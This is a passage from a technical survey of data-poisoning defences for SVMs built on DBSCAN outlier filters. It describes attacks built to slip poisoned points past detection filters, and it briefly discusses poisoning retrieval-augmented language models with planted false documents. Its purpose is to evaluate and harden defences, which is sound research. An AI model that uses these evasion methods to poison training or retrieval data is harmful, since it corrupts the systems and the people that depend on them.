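Other researchers have used DBSCAN against poisoning in systems where the clean data may not form the largest cluster. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model and send their updates to a server. *EnCAgg* (2026) assumes that honest updates are scattered because clients have different data, and that malicious ones are tightly clustered because the attackers coordinate. In that case, a filter that keeps the densest cluster could keep the malicious updates.

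*EnCAgg* relies on a few clients known to be honest. The server sorts the distances between their updates and uses a preset position in that list to choose the radius. A defender with some trusted training points could choose r for an SVM filter in a similar way, without knowing how many points are poisoned.

Some defences for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, also use DBSCAN. An attacker can plant false documents for the model to find. *GuardRAG* (2026) includes DBSCAN among four clustering methods for filtering the retrieved documents.

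*CamoDocs* (2026) reports that DBSCAN failed against an attack that spread its malicious documents out to resemble background noise. The paper used DBSCAN in place of k-means in a defence that looks for a tight cluster of malicious documents. DBSCAN either marked nearly everything as noise or found only loose clusters, and the attack succeeded 37% to 39% of the time at every radius tested.

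## Tests with attacks built against the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can look for poisoned points that do damage and still pass it. Koh and colleagues ran the main tests of such attacks on SVMs, against the five filters from the introduction: L2, slab, loss, SVD and k-nearest-neighbour. They did not test DBSCAN, and nobody seems to have published an attack on SVMs designed to get past a DBSCAN filter, so the evidence about DBSCAN is indirect.

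### What the attacker knows and may add

The attacker knows the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and may add up to 3% poison. The defender deletes the 5% of points in each class with the highest scores and trains a linear SVM on the rest.

The attacker may not know which filter the defender will use, so one set of poisoned points has to pass all five filters. Koh and colleagues run each filter separately and use the lowest of the five error rates as the attack's result. An attack that greatly raises the SVM's error under four filters but fails against the fifth therefore counts as a failure.

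Poisoned points must also be valid inputs. Pixel values have to lie between 0 and 1, and word counts have to be whole numbers. But a poisoned email doesn't have to make sense as text, because the test covers only automatic filters, though a person reading the data might spot such an email.

The attacker designs the attack assuming that the filter deletes no clean points. This simplification favours the defender, since a cleverer attacker might try to make the filter delete clean points that the SVM needs.

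### Concentrated points and constrained optimisation

Koh and colleagues attack two groups of filters in different ways. A few added points can strongly affect the k-nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters, so against this group the attacker piles the poisoned points up in a few places. Each point in a pile has close neighbours, which lowers its k-nearest-neighbour score. A pile can also pull one of the data's main directions towards itself, which lowers the SVD scores of its points. Fitting a pile reduces a model's training loss more than fitting a single stray point, so the loss filter may score the whole pile as normal.

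Concentrating poisoned points in one place does not get them past the L2 and slab filters, because both rely on the class centroids, which 3% poison can barely move. Instead, the attacker treats each filter's rule as a constraint and searches only among points that satisfy it. In principle, the attacker has to recompute the rule as the poisoned points move. With 3% poison, however, computing it once from the clean data works nearly as well, and updating it adds only a few percentage points to the error on the Enron emails. Updating matters more with 30% poison, where it increased the damage on the digits 1 and 7 from 1.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

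Both ideas are harder to apply when features must be whole numbers, such as word counts. The attacker first allows fractional counts and then rounds them at random, which scatters the piled-up points and can push some outside the L2 limit. To counter this, Koh and colleagues repeat each rounded point two or three times and limit its expected distance from the centroid after rounding.

### Why two locations are enough

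Koh and colleagues prove that restricting an attack to a few locations need not weaken it. Suppose the filter accepts a fixed region for each class, and both regions are convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If an attacker can produce a two-class SVM with some set of poisoned points, they can produce the same SVM with at most as many points at only two locations, one per class. The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies of each point, and it also covers logistic regression.

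This is because the hinge loss of a point that violates the band is 1 − y(w·x + b), which is linear in x. For example, three poisoned negatives at 1, 2 and 6 on a line have a total loss of 3 + 9w + 3b if all of them violate the band. Three copies of their average, 3, have the same total loss, so they have the same effect on the classifier. Since the region is convex, the filter accepts the average whenever it accepts the three original points. Points with zero loss don't affect the classifier, so the attacker doesn't need them.

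With more classes, an attacker may need more locations. For k classes the number is k(k − 1), or 90 for the ten digits.

A defender might delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. The assumption of a fixed region is a larger gap between theory and practice, because all these filters adapt to the data. Koh and colleagues argue that this tends to help the attacker, since concentrating points in one place usually makes the filter more likely to accept them.

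### Three attacks and what they achieved

The three attacks share the same goal but search for the poisoned points in different ways.

The influence attack extends the gradient method from the introduction. It moves two points, one per class, in the direction that raises the test loss and returns them to the permitted region whenever they leave it. Each step requires a lot of computation to determine how the trained SVM would change.

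The KKT attack avoids that calculation by choosing the outcome first. The attacker picks a bad classifier, which Koh and colleagues call the decoy, and looks for poisoned points that would make training produce it. The pulls of all the training points must balance at the SVM's optimum, a fact Talwar's proof also uses. (The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which express this balance.) The attacker knows the pull of the clean points at the decoy, and so only needs poisoned points that cancel it. To find plausible decoys, Koh and colleagues trained on the clean data together with mislabelled copies of some test points. They tried 48 decoys on Enron and 18 on the IMDB film reviews.

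The min-max attack improves on the one by Steinhardt and colleagues by also requiring each added point to have a low loss under a decoy model, so that the point draws the trained model towards the decoy.

The table gives the results at a poisoned fraction of 3%, with the filter's rule computed once from clean data. Without an attack, the error is 2.9% on Enron and 11.9% on IMDB.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
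|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On Enron, 3% is about 124 poisoned emails among 4,137 clean ones. The KKT attack was over 600 times faster than the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. An attacker with an ordinary computer can find a damaging solution to the bilevel problem in under a minute, even if the problem is hard to solve exactly.

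The attacks did less damage on the image datasets. On the photographs of dogs and fish, the influence attack raised the error from about 1% to 8%. It had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7, which agrees with the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues for small amounts of poison. The full set of ten digits was easier to attack, and the min-max attack raised the error there from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the L2 filter.

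Older attacks did much less damage under the same filters. The earlier min-max attack, even with the improved rounding, reached only 10.0% on Enron against the loss filter, because its points still had a high loss after training and the loss filter removes such points. A gradient attack without piling or the improved rounding also reached at most 10%. A version of the label-flip attack ALFA, in which the attacker adds mislabelled copies of test points, was much weaker than the new attacks. Koh and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing a filter seems to need control over the features as well as the labels.

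That conclusion makes DBSCAN's good scores against ALFA, in the experiments of Ding and colleagues, less reassuring.

### Which filters helped

Koh and colleagues also measured how much each filter limited the attacker. The L2 filter was essential, because without it an attacker can place points arbitrarily far away. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. Without it, and with 1% poison, the influence attack reached 4% error on the digits 1 and 7, and 8% on the dogs and fish. The loss filter reduced the error by a few points on Enron, mainly because rounding a word count up can give a poisoned email a high loss.

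The k-nearest-neighbour and SVD filters contributed almost nothing. This is a warning for DBSCAN, which also relies on neighbour distances.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. For many natural distributions, including the normal distribution in several dimensions, even a filter with a perfect model of the clean data can't stop an attacker from substantially distorting the data's statistics. The hinge loss is part of the weakness. With it, the poison added about 21 percentage points to the test error on Enron. If the SVM minimised the number of training errors instead, 3% of poison could raise its error on the clean training data by at most three percentage points. At worst, the best classifier for the clean data also gets every poisoned point wrong, so a classifier with fewer errors overall can exceed its errors on the clean data by at most the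 number of poisoned points. But minimising the number of errors is one of the hard problems from the section on robust fitting.

### Stronger regularisation and wrong guesses by the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally increased the error under the L2 filter, even though it limits how far any one point can change the model. They tested this on Enron with attacks built for λ = 0.09, varying the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. The same poisoned points passed the filter at every λ, so the change in error came entirely from the training. A strongly regularised model has less freedom to fit both a small group of poisoned points and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse.

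This is compatible with the result of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who use strong regularisation to certify an SVM against label flips. Their attacker can't move any points, so each point's influence on the SVM stays within known limits. An attacker who chooses the features can place every poisoned point where it has the most influence.

Strong regularisation made the loss filter more effective, because it changed the trained model and gave some poisoned points a high loss. The attacks also differed in how much a wrong guess about λ weakened them. At λ = 0.009 under L2, the error from the influence attack fell below 10%, while min-max still caused 22%.

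Koh and colleagues then changed the defender's training in two other ways, first stopping after a single pass through the data and then replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. So a filter that depends on the defender's model is harder to evade when the attacker doesn't know that model. DBSCAN doesn't depend on the model, so it wouldn't benefit in the same way. It might benefit if the attacker doesn't know r, since the defender's choice of r depends on how many poisoned points they expect.

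### Would these attacks get past DBSCAN?

The two-location theorem does not carry over directly, because the region that DBSCAN accepts is neither convex nor fixed.

Convexity matters if a class has a curved shape. Suppose the clean negatives form a crescent and the attacker wants to place one poisoned point near each tip. The average of the two points lies in the hollow of the crescent, where there may be no clean point within r, so DBSCAN would delete a pile placed there. The attacker would have to keep the points at separate locations. For a fixed region of any shape in d dimensions, Carathéodory's theorem implies that d + 1 locations per class are always enough. This bound is three for a crescent in the plane but 5,117 for Enron, far more than the 124 poisoned points available.

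This gives the defender little protection, because the attacker can search only a convex part of the region. A ball of radius r around a single core point is convex, and if the core points are fixed, DBSCAN accepts everything inside it. The theorem therefore applies again to attacks within one such ball per class. These attacks may be weaker than attacks that use the whole region, by an amount that depends on r.

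With many features, r can be very large. Suppose a class has 1,000 points with 784 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical point lies 28 from the class mean and about 37 from its nearest neighbour, so r has to be around 37 for DBSCAN to group the class into one cluster. A poisoned point 24 from the mean is about √(24² + 28²) ≈ 37 from a typical clean point and closer to many others, so DBSCAN keeps it. If the class means are 10 apart, an attacker can place that point 14 beyond the centre of the opposite class.

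In this example, an L2 filter that deletes 5% of the class accepts points up to about 29 from the mean, so DBSCAN is only slightly stricter. Slab does far better because clean points vary by only about 1 along the line between the centroids, which makes the poisoned point stand out. Real images have a much lower intrinsic dimension than this example, which leaves the attacker less room. The real datasets that Ding and colleagues used have only 16 to 112 features, so their results may not hold for data like Enron's.

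The other difference is that DBSCAN's region changes with the poisoned points. Piling them up helps against the k-nearest-neighbour filter wherever the pile is, but helps against the largest-cluster rule only if the pile is connected to the main cluster, since 3% of the data can't form the largest cluster when the clean points form a single cluster. An attacker can connect the pile with a chain like the one in the section on guarantees. At MinPts = 5, the chain crosses a gap of 10r with about 20 points, which leaves about 104 of the attacker's 124 points on Enron for the pile. At MinPts = 50, each step needs 17 points, so the same gap would take about 170, more than the attacker has.

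The attacker would also have to predict the radius r, which the defender tunes on data that already contain the poison. A chain that holds at one radius may break at the one the defender chooses. This dependence of r on the poisoned data could make DBSCAN harder to attack than L2 or slab, whose rules hardly change at 3%. It could also give the attacker new options, such as adding points that increase r.

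Min-max looks like the easiest of the three attacks to adapt, because it doesn't need a convex region. A researcher could build it against the simplified DBSCAN filter from the section on guarantees, since the highest-loss point is easy to find for that filter. They could then test whether the attack also gets past the real filter.

### Attacks on clustering algorithms

*Is data clustering in adversarial settings secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) tests attacks on clustering itself, with no classifier trained afterwards. It studies single-linkage clustering, which joins the closest groups first. In experiments on malware samples and handwritten digits, adding a relatively small share of attack points badly disturbed the clusters, and some of these points could hide inside existing clusters. The result is relevant to DBSCAN because, when every point is a core point, DBSCAN produces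 the same clusters as single-linkage clustering cut off at distance r.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, attacked the DBSCAN clustering in AnDarwin, a tool that finds plagiarised Android apps by grouping apps with similar code. The attacker inserts fake apps that bridge the space between two clusters, so that DBSCAN merges them. The aim is to produce so many false alarms that the analyst loses confidence in the tool. On a sample of 273 clusters with 1,394 apps, even a few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection.

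The analyst can make bridges more expensive by raising MinPts or requiring greater similarity. Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, estimate the maximum number of fake apps per bridge as

(1 + T′)/(1 − T′) − 1, where T′ = T^(2/(MinPts − 1)).

T is the smallest similarity at which two apps count as neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. For T = 0.8, a bridge takes 8 fake apps at MinPts = 3, 17 at MinPts = 5 and 44 at MinPts = 11, plus up to 2 × MinPts more to secure its ends. The number of fake apps needed therefore rises roughly in proportion to MinPts. But Crussell and Kegelmeyer warn that stricter settings also make the tool miss real plagiarism. In an SVM filter, stricter settings similarly delete clean points from the sparse parts of a class.

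Crussell and Kegelmeyer had more success with a second filter. They trained a classifier on several measures of how unusual each point is, using data they had tampered with themselves, and used it to remove the fake apps. Training on as few as five simulated merges gave nearly perfect recovery. The test favored the defender, though, because the simulated and real attackers chose which clusters to merge in the same way. Crussell and Kegelmeyer left testing the case where the two differ for future work.

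A newer attack, *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024), alters existing points instead of adding new ones. It mainly targets HDBSCAN*, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts its radius to different parts of the data. The attacker knows the algorithm, controls some of the points (typically 1% to 20% in the experiments), and tries to make the clusters as different as possible from the original ones while changing few features. Sonic tests each candidate change with a fast approximate algorithm that updates only the altered points, rather than reclustering the whole dataset. With 1% of the points under attack on MNIST, it ran 27 times faster than an attack that reclusters everything and did similar damage. Points altered to disrupt HDBSCAN* also disrupted other algorithms, including DBSCAN, so an attacker may not need to know which one the defender uses.

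*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2020) also requires that an altered point not look like an outlier. If such points also damaged an SVM, a defender who deleted only DBSCAN's outliers would probably miss them.

None of these tests included training an SVM on the result. Villani and colleagues measure damage by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two clusterings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. A low value doesn't always mean a filter has failed, and the same disturbance can affect the two DBSCAN defences very differently.

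For example, Villani and colleagues push images of the digit 0 towards a cluster of 4s. If the two clusters merge, Curie can no longer pick out flipped labels. Such a merger doesn't affect the largest-cluster rule, which handles each class separately. But an attacker who can alter existing points, unlike one who can only add them, could remove the links that hold a clean class together.

### A recent parallel in regression

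An attacker doesn't always need to know the filter. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, attacked models that predict a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and maximises

α × (damage to predictions) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection).

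The risk of detection depends on how far the poisoned points lie from the predictions of a model trained on clean data, allowing for the usual size of that model's errors. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. Damage and detection risk are rescaled first because otherwise one would far outweigh the other.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested several defences on four datasets. TRIM alternates between fitting the model and keeping the points it fits best, much like the algorithm of Kanamori and colleagues. Huber regression limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER deletes points that pull the model in unusual directions. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these defences gave worse predictions than no defence. Some also did harm at α = 1 once poisoned points made up more than about 15% of the training set.

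The experiments poisoned up to 45% of the training set, a poisoned fraction of 82% relative to the clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such amounts are realistic when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. To prepare for this much poisoning, they set the defences that delete a fixed number of points to reject 40% of them. At lower levels of poisoning, those defences had to delete a lot of clean data, which may account for some of the harm. A DBSCAN defender who overestimates the number of poisoned points would face the same problem.

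In a synthetic example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points but still began to miss some of them when they made up about 24% of the training set. By then the poison had shifted the model so far that clean points no longer fit it clearly better than poisoned ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and deletes points that lie too far from their predictions, given that uncertainty. It doesn't require the number of poisoned points as an input, and it did better than most of the other defences when many points were poisoned. They did not build an attack specifically against BayesClean, so its results are open to the same doubt as DBSCAN's.

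The study found that keeping poisoned points near the clean data can be enough to get past defences the attacker knows nothing about, though it didn't include DBSCAN or SVMs. The finding is still relevant because the largest-cluster rule accepts such points by design. Whether they could do much harm to an SVM would depend on the dataset.

### What a fair test of a DBSCAN filter would include

A fair test would run the attack against the complete filter, including the step that chooses the radius r. An attack built for one fixed radius might fail only because the defender's radius was slightly different, so its failure would be weak evidence that the filter stops an attacker who allows for the change. The attacker should be able to use some of the points to form a chain, even if the filter deletes a few of them. The test should also include attacks that make DBSCAN delete useful clean points,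 which Koh and colleagues left out.

The defender should not know how many points are poisoned, so a researcher could run the filter with several guesses, such as 0%, 3% and 10%, on both clean and poisoned data. This would show how much the filter reduces accuracy when there is no attack, and how quickly its protection weakens when the guess is wrong. To test how much the attacker's knowledge matters, the researcher could also hide the guess, the value of MinPts or the regularisation from the attacker.

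The digits 1 and 7 are a poor test at 3% poisoning, because the L2 and slab filters already protect them. Enron and IMDB are better, since the published attacks do serious damage there despite five filters. They would also show whether DBSCAN works with thousands of word counts, where distances are less informative. A dataset with few features and a clear gap between the classes, such as Letter, would be a useful comparison.

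The researcher has to check that the attack is strong before crediting the filter. At a poisoned fraction of 30% on the digits 1 and 7, the influence attack of Koh and colleagues raised the error by at most 7.5 percentage points, whereas a different method used by Steinhardt and colleagues raised it by 39 points. Koh and colleagues suggest that a poor step size or starting point may explain the gap. Anyone who had tried only the weaker attack would have thought the filters much safer than they were. A good check is to run the adapted attack without a filter, then with the L2 and slab filters, and compare the damage with the published results.

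The main result should be the trained SVM's error rate under the worst of several attacks, compared with the error when only the L2 and slab filters are used. The F1 score is less informative because a filter could remove 95% of the poisoned points and still leave the few that do most of the damage, or remove all of them along with the clean points that determine the boundary. Since slab checks the direction in which DBSCAN may be loosest, the test should also combine slab with DBSCAN and use an attack built to pass both.
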